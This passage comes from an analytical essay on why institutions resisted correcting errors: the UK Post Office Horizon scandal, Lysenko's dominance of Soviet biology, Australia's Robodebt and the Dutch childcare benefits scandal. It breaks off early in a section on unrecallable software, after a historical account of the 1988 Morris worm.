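An example with invented numbers shows the size of this mistake. Suppose a bug gives 100 of 10,000 branches a false shortfall, and 80 of those 100 complain. Suppose 2 per cent of the other 9,900 branches, or 198, also complain about shortfalls with ordinary causes. The chance that the bug hit a randomly chosen branch is 1 per cent, but the chance that it hit a branch that complained is 80 out of 278, or 29 per cent.

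Bugs also affected some branches more than others. When the Post Office's barrister compared them to lightning, Coyne said it would be very unusual for lightning to hit one person five times. The Dalmellington bug had apparently affected one branch five times.

In December 2019 Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. Both sides' experts agreed that the current version was relatively robust, partly because the Post Office had found bugs in live use and had them fixed. So for most of the twenty years the Post Office was slowly getting the software corrected while still holding subpostmasters to debts that the bugs had created. Days before the ruling, the Post Office had settled with the claimants for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs and the funder's share.

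The ruling did not quash any convictions. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions and quashed 39. It held that failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible in those cases, and that bringing the prosecutions at all had been an affront to the conscience of the court. It upheld the other three because Horizon's data had not been essential to them. But each person had to appeal separately, and many never came forward. By the start of 2024, the courts had quashed only about a hundred convictions.

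In January 2024 ITV broadcast a four-part drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. It revealed little beyond what the courts had already established, but it angered millions of viewers, and within ten days the government had promised a law. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, passed that May, quashed whole classes of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own. The Ministry of Justice had identified 611 convictions quashed under the Act by March 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

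Some lawyers objected to Parliament overturning court verdicts, and ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people. The objection has some force, since the Court of Appeal had shown in *Hamilton* that it could tell sound convictions from unsound ones. But at the pace of the appeals, many innocent people would have died before the courts cleared them.

### The Inquiry and the position in late 2026

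In the volume published in July 2025, Williams estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted on Horizon evidence across the United Kingdom and about 10,000 were eligible for redress. The Post Office told him of 13 people, six of them former postmasters, whose families say that Horizon drove them to suicide. He could not make a definite finding that Horizon caused these deaths, but he did not rule it out as "a real possibility". At least 59 other people told the Inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

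He also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could produce false shortfalls. He has left the evidence for this to later volumes, and the law bars him from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry plans to publish the remaining volumes together, after giving the people criticised in them a chance to respond. They are expected in early 2027, according to UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which summarises BBC reporting.

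The police are waiting for those volumes before they set a new timetable. They began assessing Fujitsu's evidence in 2020, after Fraser raised concerns about it, and widened their work into a national investigation in 2024. Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that by the end of November 2026 the police were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. They had 135 investigators, but their commander had said earlier in the year that he needed 210 to get the files to prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

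Redress has gone faster. By 30 September 2026 claimants had received about £1,731 million, and the schemes had settled 87 per cent of the claims they had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The recipients numbered more than 14,000, well above Williams's estimate of a year earlier. Taxpayers have borne the cost. Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute, but as of March 2026 it had paid nothing towards a bill of about £2 billion. In June a committee of MPs was still urging it to make an interim payment, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

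The government has limited ability to put pressure on Fujitsu because it depends on the company for other systems. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025) pointed out that one of these is a network police forces use to share information, which raised questions about a conflict of interest in the investigation. The current version of Horizon may also be less sound than Fraser and the experts believed in 2019. Williams has said that evidence from Fujitsu and from postmasters who use it casts some doubt on their view.

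The government has meanwhile begun to look into software that branches used before Horizon. Some branches used a program called Capture between 1992 and 2000, and a 2024 review found that it too was probably faulty. Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal* that an independent investigator is now to examine other pre-Horizon software. People accused in the 1990s have had more time to lose their papers, and the MPs' report in March warned that incomplete records could leave eligible people out.

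Even where records survive, some people do not reply to officials. According to the same report, 174 people had not answered letters from the Ministry of Justice asking for information that might clear their names. Neil Hudgell, a lawyer for claimants, told the MPs that many were unable to deal with the letters because their convictions had left them with trauma, fear and mistrust.

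## How did Lysenko's school hold off correction in Soviet biology for three decades?

Unlike the Post Office, which could delay the courts but not choose the judges, Trofim Lysenko had the backing of a government that decided which scientists kept their posts and what they could teach. He came from a Ukrainian peasant family and made his name at the end of the 1920s with a way of treating seed. By the mid-1930s he was attacking genetics. Until 1948, many Soviet biologists said openly that his main claims were wrong. His school dominated Soviet biology until October 1964, when the Communist Party removed his last patron, Nikita Khrushchev.

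### What Lysenko claimed

Winter wheat needs a period of cold before it will form ears, so farmers sow it in autumn, and a hard winter may kill it. Lysenko proposed moistening and chilling the seed, then sowing it in spring, a method he called vernalization. The effect is real, and botanists still use the word. But *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) notes that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied it without finding that it raised yields.

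Lysenko also believed that the treatment changed the plant's heredity, a form of the old idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Geneticists held that a plant inherits genes, carried on the chromosomes in its cells. Cold or good soil changes how the plant grows but does not change its genes to match. Genes do sometimes mutate, but chilling a plant does not produce the particular mutation a breeder wants.

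A simple way to test these views is to chill some winter wheat, sow it in spring, and sow its seed the following spring without chilling. The new plants should form ears if Lysenko was right, but will need cold again if the geneticists were. Impure seed can give a false result. If the bag contains a few grains of spring wheat, only those will ripen in the second year, and an experimenter who saves their seed will soon have a field of spring wheat and think he has converted the winter wheat.

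To avoid the trap, a breeder has to start with a pure strain, count the plants and work out whether chance could explain the result. Lysenko denied that strains could be absolutely pure, and he rejected statistics. In 1948 he complained that geneticists had turned biology into "bare statistics" and declared that "science is the enemy of chance", according to the translation in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948).

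### Questionnaires in place of trials

In November 1929 four specialists in breeding and plant physiology wrote in a farming newspaper that vernalization was promising but needed thorough testing before farms adopted it. The government ordered farms to start using it in 1931. Memorial University's *Science & Politics in the Soviet Union* records that Lysenko claimed yield gains of 15 per cent without controlled experiments, although tests had shown only marginal gains. His evidence came from questionnaires that farms filled in, according to A Medley of Potpourri (2019), a blog. It is a weak source, but the claim fits what better sources say about his methods.

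In a controlled trial, an agronomist sows treated and untreated seed of one variety on neighbouring plots, in many fields, and reports every result. A questionnaire relies on farms to report their own results. For example, 1,000 farms might try a treatment that does nothing, and by chance half might harvest 15 per cent more than usual and half 15 per cent less. If 90 per cent of the farms with larger harvests reply but only 30 per cent of those with smaller harvests do, the replies will show an average gain of 7.5 per cent.

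By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took an unrealistic amount of labour and could reduce germination. But Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. This gave Soviet farm managers an added reason to keep quiet about bad results, since reporting a poor harvest could start a search for saboteurs.

Hunger made Lysenko's promises attractive. Stalin had forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain, and about 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Geneticists said they could breed new varieties in four or five years, but Lysenko said he could do it in two or three. When he failed, he promised something else. In the late 1940s he promised a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kg per hectare, about twenty times the normal Soviet harvest.

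### Posts, journals and the police

Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, helped Lysenko's early career. He was the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which ran a national network of research institutes. The historian Roll-Hansen (2010) notes in *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* that Vavilov was still vigorously defending Lysenko in the summer of 1935. In a later review, Roll-Hansen (2013) adds that Vavilov admired Lysenko's work on how plants develop, which was modest but genuine. Vavilov doubted Lysenko's genetics from the start but hesitated to say so publicly, because he hoped that proper experiments would eventually convince even the political leaders.

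The government dismissed Vavilov as president of the agricultural academy in 1935. During the Great Purge, Stalin's campaign of mass arrests and executions, the state shot his successor and 11 more of the academy's 52 members. Borinskaya and colleagues say many geneticists and agronomists who opposed Lysenko died in these years, though nobody has exact numbers. Lysenko became president of the academy in 1938.

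In October 1939, a philosophical journal let geneticists and Lysenko's supporters speak at a conference in Moscow. Vavilov said in his speech, printed in *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov, 1940), that the agriculture ministry was making every breeding station adopt Lysenko's methods, although no experiment had shown a need for it. Soviet students were learning genetics from a translation of an American textbook published in 1932. Lysenko's side had a widely distributed journal, *Vernalization*, while geneticists could publish only shortened versions of specialised papers.

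Vavilov asked for a second journal, translations of the best foreign books, more open conferences, and experiments by both sides on the disputed questions. He also asked that farms adopt only methods that had passed an exact test. He cited American farmers as evidence that genetics had practical value. They had sown over 15 million acres with hybrid maize in 1938 and harvested two and a half million tons more as a result.

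Lysenko replied that the government had ordered a hardy rye for the Siberian steppe within two to three years and that he would have to answer for it. He said he would welcome even a hint from the geneticists of how to produce it in that time. The geneticists could not honestly promise to do that, so they looked unhelpful to officials who needed grain.

Four months before the conference, Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, had complained to the prime minister, Molotov, that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in January 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. At the plant-breeding institute, which Vavilov had also headed, a former student who had changed sides dismissed almost all of Vavilov's followers. At least ten of the institute's leading researchers were shot or died in prison.

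### The session of August 1948

Biologists went on teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko. After the war they sent the Party's Central Committee many complaints, and in 1947 and early 1948 leading biologists attacked his views at conferences at Moscow State University. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Central Committee's science section and whose father was one of Stalin's senior colleagues, told officials that Lysenko was trying to suppress other approaches. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign, but Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance, according to Seventeen Moments' *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*.

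Lysenko then drafted a report on the state of biology. Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*, describes how Lysenko and Georgy Malenkov, a senior Party figure, went to Stalin's office on the night of 27 July to have it approved. Stalin had edited the report closely. Four days later Lysenko delivered it to about 700 people at a session of the Lenin Academy.

Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics or the freedom to discuss it. One of them, the botanist Petr Zhukovskii, doubted Lysenko's claim that grafting one plant onto another could mix their heredity, and suggested that ordinary cross-pollination explained the results. Lysenko presented tomatoes in reply. He said that six plants grown from the seed of a grafted tomato had the leaves of the other variety, and that several of those also had its yellow fruit, whereas a cross would have given red. This was a real argument, but he did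 not say how many plants he had grown or how ungrafted ones had turned out.

Lysenko began his closing speech by announcing that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it". Anyone who went on defending genetics was now defying the Party. Of the eight who had defended it, three recanted at once and four later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused. The Party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

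On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's biology. Borinskaya and colleagues take their figures from Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed the Soviet Academy of Sciences' commission on the history of genetics. He counted 127 teachers dismissed that autumn, including 66 professors, and estimated that several thousand people in total were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions. Officials also destroyed textbooks and stocks of mutant strains, so geneticists who kept their laboratories might have had nothing to work on.

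Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and the president of the Academy of Sciences, endorsed Lysenko in public but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful". In return for the endorsement, he was able to handle the purge of the Academy himself, and the Academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

### Did the bomb save physics?

Soviet physics escaped a similar takeover, and people often say this was because Stalin needed an atomic bomb. Borinskaya and colleagues support this view. They write that Party ideologists chose a "Lysenko" for each discipline after 1948, and that only the military value of nuclear research stopped a planned session to condemn quantum physics and relativity.

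The bomb is a good explanation for the cancelled session but not for what happened earlier. In the 1930s, the Soviet Union had no bomb project to protect its physicists. The police arrested Lev Landau, one of the country's best theorists, in 1938 and held him for a year. The purge also hit astrophysics, according to *Anti-science kills*. Yet nobody managed to replace quantum mechanics with a home-grown doctrine the way Lysenko was already replacing genetics.

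Roll-Hansen thinks it mattered that physics had a well-established theoretical tradition. Genetics and plant physiology were young and still controversial, and the state had built its agricultural institutes so fast that it could not keep up the usual standards for staff. Mistakes were also easier to detect in physics. If the physics behind a bomb is wrong, the bomb fails its test in front of the people who ordered it. A bad harvest can have many causes, so Lysenko could always blame something other than his methods.

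### How genetics came back

The first signs of change came while Stalin was alive. He had received reports of Lysenko's failures, and in 1952 he allowed a botanical journal to print an article attacking Lysenko's views on species. Stalin died in March 1953. Lysenko made new promises about yields to Khrushchev, who became his next protector, but censorship and repression eased.

In October 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter, written by three biologists, asking the Party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. The signatories included Landau, two other future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, and heads of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could hardly punish as it had punished plant breeders. Lysenko lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy in 1956. Over the next two years geneticists set up laboratories inside physics institutes, where Lysenko's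 allies had little influence.

But Khrushchev kept Lysenko as his adviser on agriculture, and it was still unsafe to criticise Lysenko, who regained the presidency for a year in 1961. His protection ended only when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. In 1965 a commission from the Academy of Sciences examined the records of his experimental farm outside Moscow, where he claimed to have bred cows that gave richer milk, and found that he had made no sound comparisons to support his claims. Scientists could have made the same check at any time in the previous thirty years if anyone had been able to order it.

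Recovery was slow even then. Lysenko's followers still ran university departments and trained students. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of the Lenin Academy until 1978. An unofficial ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

### Why the evidence was not enough

Detection and attribution worked reasonably well in this case. Vavilov explained what was wrong in 1939, and geneticists abroad agreed with him. In 1946 Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had emigrated to the United States, translated one of Lysenko's books so that his colleagues could judge it. But Soviet geneticists lacked authority, which lay with Lysenko's protectors.

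Foreign support may even have hurt Soviet geneticists. After the Cold War began, Stalin distrusted anyone who sided with Western colleagues. Krementsov (1996), in *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics*, complains that historians had tended to explain the affair by domestic causes alone. Roll-Hansen suggests that the leaders sincerely believed Lysenko and expected the rest of the world to eventually agree with him. If so, they would have taken foreign criticism only as a sign that others were behind.

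A patron could still change his mind, as Stalin perhaps began to do in 1952, and the 1955 letter had some effect while Khrushchev was in power. But each gain depended on the leader continuing to allow it, and Khrushchev reversed part of what the letter had achieved.

### Ideology or the promise of grain

Historians disagree about why Soviet leaders chose Lysenko. David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), put less weight on Marxist theory than on farm officials who wanted quick results and judged science by what it promised them. Loren Graham also argued that nothing in Marxist philosophy required the inheritance of acquired characters. Zhores Medvedev and Valery Soyfer, both biologists who had lived under the system, wrote more about political terror and Lysenko's own conduct.

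Roll-Hansen blames an official theory of science, the "practice criterion of truth", which made economic success, as politicians judged it, the main test of a theory. Over two decades this weakened scientists' independent judgement on anything politically important. He thinks the leaders' wilfulness alone does not explain the delay in correction.

Stalin's edits to Lysenko's 1948 speech do not fit a purely ideological account. He systematically cut its references to "bourgeois science", apparently because he wanted the doctrine to stand as true for everyone. But he did believe the doctrine, and in October 1947 he had written to Lysenko that theirs was the only scientific approach to biology. The promise of quick yields explains Lysenko's rise in the early 1930s well. It is a weaker explanation for Stalin's support in 1948, because Lysenko had been breaking such promises for over a decade.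 By then, Stalin's personal conviction probably mattered more.

### How much harm did the doctrine do to harvests?

Lysenko did not yet run Soviet agriculture during the famine of 1932–33, although popular accounts sometimes blame him for the Soviet famines. Collectivisation and the seizure of grain are enough to explain most of the deaths in those years. Another famine after the war killed about 2 million people, and Borinskaya and colleagues argue that it helped Lysenko, because Stalin needed someone to blame for the state of farming.

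Lysenko's methods did damage. Vernalization wasted labour and seed, and some breeding stations gave up crossing wheat and barley to try grafting instead. The greater harm may have been that Soviet farmers got other advances late or never. Vavilov's examples in 1939 were hybrid maize and a Canadian wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease that was ruining Soviet spring wheat. Soviet officials also disregarded Alexander Serebrovsky's proposal to control insect pests by altering their chromosomes. According to *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly*, he had worked out the idea decades before scientists elsewhere took it up.

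These losses are hard to quantify, partly because some breeders quietly ignored the doctrine. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had studied under Vavilov, used genetics to produce a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, but at the 1948 session he credited it to Lysenko's biology.

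## Why did governments resist correcting Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

The Australian and Dutch governments both spent years demanding money from people who did not owe it, despite written objections from a government lawyer in each country. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. The Dutch tax office wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. Both countries have independent courts, ombudsmen and a free press, so officials who pointed out mistakes in the benefits system faced none of the risks that Soviet geneticists did.

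### How averaging created a debt

Most Australian benefits for people of working age depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had records of the earnings recipients reported each fortnight. The tax office had records of what their employers had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt compared the two. If a recipient could not explain a difference, a computer divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the recipient's fortnightly income.

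Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, then is unemployed and claims benefit for the 13 fortnights from January to June. If her employer reports the whole financial year as her period of work, averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also, in round figures, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and that recipients lose 50 cents of it for each dollar they earn above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 she would be due only A$100, so the computer calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. DHS then adds a 10 per cent penalty, although she owes nothing.

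With the exact dates of her job, the computer would have averaged her income over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give exact dates, and few recipients had a steady income. According to The Conversation, income was stable over a financial year for under 3 per cent of people on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit.

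The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the method in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. For years, DHS had compared the same records only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to check, usually by asking employers for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible.

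The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, so recipients lost if the evidence was missing. DHS had legal powers to get pay records from employers, but it now left recipients to disprove the debt, much as the Post Office left subpostmasters to disprove Horizon's shortfalls. DHS asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so DHS could expect averaging to decide most cases.

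### The legal advice of 2014

Officials knew of the fault before the first letter went out. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required using actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 DHS told ministers that, in DSS's view, Parliament would have to change the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that the departments should work on this.

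By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that DHS would assess income the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission pointed out that a bill would have had to change the basis for benefits people had received years earlier, and would certainly have met opposition.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, deliberately misled two DSS officials by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. He knew averaging would be central to it. DSS was the only department with both the legal advice and a say in the proposal.

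### How the Ombudsman came to clear the scheme

By the end of 2016, the press was reporting many complaints about false debts. DHS paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, opened an inquiry. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first response to the Ombudsman. The second response included the advice but claimed that DHS had since changed its plans for averaging, that DSS had therefore stopped asking for legislation, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson knew all three claims were misleading.

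In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and DHS resumed it. The inquiry did more damage than no inquiry would have, because it gave officials who did not know how the department had obtained this clearance reason to think the legal question was settled. The scheme continued for another two and a half years.

### Avoidance of precedent

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which decided the matter afresh. Its first tier sat in private, usually without anyone from DHS, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then appeal to a second tier, which usually published its decisions, and from there to the Federal Court, whose rulings bind the government.

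Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-tier tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis of averaging. The department challenged none of them. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, asked the department to explain the legal basis and invited it to the hearing. The department sent no one, and its written reply did not answer two of his questions. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It also did not tell the tribunal about his ruling in later cases, although its duties in litigation required it to do so.

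A department can lose case after case in this way and still keep its rule. By early 2023, Robodebt was known to have wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). At that average, giving up 431 debts would cost under A$1 million, while losing one case in the Federal Court could cost all A$750 million. Each successful appeal also ended the dispute for the person who had a reason to take it further. In May 2018 an internal recommendation was not to challenge one decision, because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

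In 1974, the American legal scholar Marc Galanter described the general pattern, in which parties that are often in court ("repeat players") can settle the cases likely to produce a bad rule for them and fight those likely to produce a good one. Someone with a single debt of A$2,000 has no reason to care about the rule once the debt is gone.

The department defended itself by saying that tribunal members disagreed about averaging. About 114 decisions did accept it, but The Canberra Times reported the Royal Commission's finding that these had not considered the relevant law. A DHS manager responsible for appeals told the Commission that her branch could not possibly read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Only about 60 a year rejected averaging. Her answer is fair for one manager, but it does not excuse the departments, which had no system for picking out the important decisions,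 as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) notes.

### How the Dutch tax office treated parents

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and checks the claim afterwards. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the office held that they had no right to any benefit that year and reclaimed all of it. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000 of it, and a parent can prove payments of only €9,500. A proportionate rule would cut the benefit by 5 per cent and reclaim €450. The all-or-nothing rule reclaimed €9,000, twenty times as much, and a missing signature or receipt could trigger it.

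In 2013 Dutch television reported that a gang was bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register for benefits they were not entitled to. MPs demanded a tougher approach. The tax office set up a team to investigate childminding agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of helping people cheat, and treated each agency's customers as a group. In 2014, before examining their claims, it stopped payments to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The families then had to prove they were entitled to the money, often without being told which document was missing.

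The office also used a computer model that scored applications for the risk of error and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. Until October 2018, one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled this discriminatory. Checking one group more than another can also mislead an office about where the errors are. If 10 per cent of claims in each of two groups contain errors, and staff check half of one group's claims but a tenth of the other's, they will find five times as many errors per claimant in the first group. A model trained on those totals would rate the first group as riskier.

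The model only selected people for checking, though it has become the best-known part of the scandal. The recovery rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts regardless of why someone was checked, and the Eindhoven families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used.

### A court that endorsed the error

Australian claimants did not get a binding ruling on averaging until November 2019. Dutch parents got binding rulings on the all-or-nothing rule years earlier, but those rulings made their position worse. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held for years that the law required the tax office to reclaim the full amount, and lower courts followed it. Parents who lost at the Council of State had no further appeal within the country, and officials could say with some justification that they were applying the law as the judges read it.

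On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the office could reduce a claim proportionately. Parliament had not changed the relevant law, so the office could have done this all along. The president of the court's judicial division later apologised for keeping to the strict reading for too long.

The office stopped the Eindhoven families' payments before investigating them, which the strict reading does not explain. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits department, wrote a memo advising that the office had acted reprehensibly towards these families and should compensate them. Her managers set the advice aside, and MPs did not see the memo until October 2020. The Dutch National Ombudsman also criticised the families' treatment in August 2017. In 2019 some parents who asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out, so they could not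 tell what the office had held against them.

### Why officials resisted

The Australian government was already counting on the savings from Robodebt. It expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and twice extended the scheme to further years. If a minister stopped it, the government would have to find the money elsewhere. In the Netherlands, the tax office's extra work against benefit fraud was supposed to recover enough money to cover its own cost. A team with such a target will seem to be failing if it finds that most of the people it suspects are honest.

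The governments' fear of liability grew the longer they delayed. Robodebt wrongly collected nearly A$190 million a year on average, so each year that officials did not admit the mistake added about that much to the eventual refunds. In the Dutch case, compensating the Eindhoven families would have invited claims from everyone else the tax office had treated in the same way.

Politicians in both countries had also promised to be tough on fraud. Morrison said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was tiny, and noted that tough talk on fraud was not confined to one party. Such talk makes errors harder to detect, because an official who expects cheats will tend to hear a complaint about a false debt as an excuse. The reversed burden of proof made this worse, because many of the people who had to produce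 the evidence were poor, ill or no longer at the address on the letter, and the system treated a lack of reply as confirmation of the debt.

Some of the officials' explanations have merit. DHS staff had used averaging before Robodebt in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, points out that the anti-corruption inquiry supported his evidence about this practice. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the inquiry blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice that he was getting misleading advice.

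The two Australian inquiries disagree about whether officials could have believed that the scheme no longer needed legislation. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it possible that colleagues had persuaded Withnell of it by late February 2015, so it did not find that he had meant to mislead Cabinet.

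Honest mistakes can explain much of what happened in both countries, especially the actions of people who relied on the Ombudsman's clearance or on the Council of State. But they cannot explain the misleading answers to the Ombudsman, or a recommendation to avoid an appeal because the public might learn what it was about.

### What forced correction

In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took two test cases to the Federal Court. In the first, the government reduced the debt to zero before the hearing, which left the court nothing to decide. It did the same in the second, Deanna Amato's, but it had also seized her tax refund, and the court still had to decide her claim for interest on that money. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government announced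 on 19 November that it would no longer raise debts by averaging alone. Eight days later it conceded Amato's case, and the court declared that her debt had no legal basis.

In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging and settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. A Federal Court judge wrote in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, after the claimants' lawyers reopened the case with evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered.

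Dutch parents made progress mainly because of Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the Eindhoven families; reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws; and two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, who kept asking for documents. The affair became widely known in September 2018. The minister responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and blamed ministers, Parliament and the courts.

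The cabinet resigned over the report on 15 January 2021. At the election in March, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats, and he stayed in office. Voters could have removed him, but a general election decides many questions at once, and the affected families were a small part of the electorate. In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry reported in *Blind to People and the Law* that all three branches of the state had failed the families and that it could happen again.

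### Accountability and redress by 2026

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”* records that the NACC initially declined to investigate. It began only in April 2025. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone for prosecution. Withnell and Wilson had made important admissions when the NACC questioned them, but prosecutors cannot legally use those answers in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak. Such questioning powers help an inquiry establish what happened but can make it harder to punish anyone. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 when the government took it from her bank account in 2017, called the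 outcome "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

Dutch redress has been slow. The government promised a flat payment of €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, with more for those who could show greater losses. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised more than half of them as victims, far more than the original estimate of 26,000. The work was still going on in 2026 under Sandra Palmen, who had written the memo and was now the minister with special responsibility for redress.

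Australia replaced its tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, can compel a department to attend, and has a senior panel whose rulings other members must take into account. Kyrou, a judge who has led the tribunal, believes it would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could still have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle. Carney (2026) argues in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that the law now deals well with individual grievances but not with systemic harm.

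The new rules do not require a department to agree with the tribunal. In August 2024, the old tribunal, then in its last months, cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment, another way of spreading earnings over fortnights. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DSS announced that October that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law.

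## What happens when released software cannot be recalled?

The Australian government could stop Robodebt once it decided to, because the program ran on the government's own computers. It may be impossible for anyone to stop software that copies itself or that thousands of people have copied. Even if its maker knows what is wrong with it, they may have no way to reach the copies.

### The Morris worm

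A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the Internet, which at the time linked about 60,000 computers, many at universities and laboratories. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal. He designed the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

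Spafford, writing before the trial in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), was more cautious about the motive. The code contained nothing designed to damage files, but it also contained nothing to halt the worm's spread, and people who had studied it thought an accidental release unlikely.

The worm got in through flaws in two common programs, by guessing passwords, and through a feature that let users move between linked computers without a password. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and attract attention, so the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris realised that system managers could turn this check against him by making their computers falsely report an infection. He therefore had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. (Spafford read the code slightly differently, as making one copy in seven skip the check altogether.)

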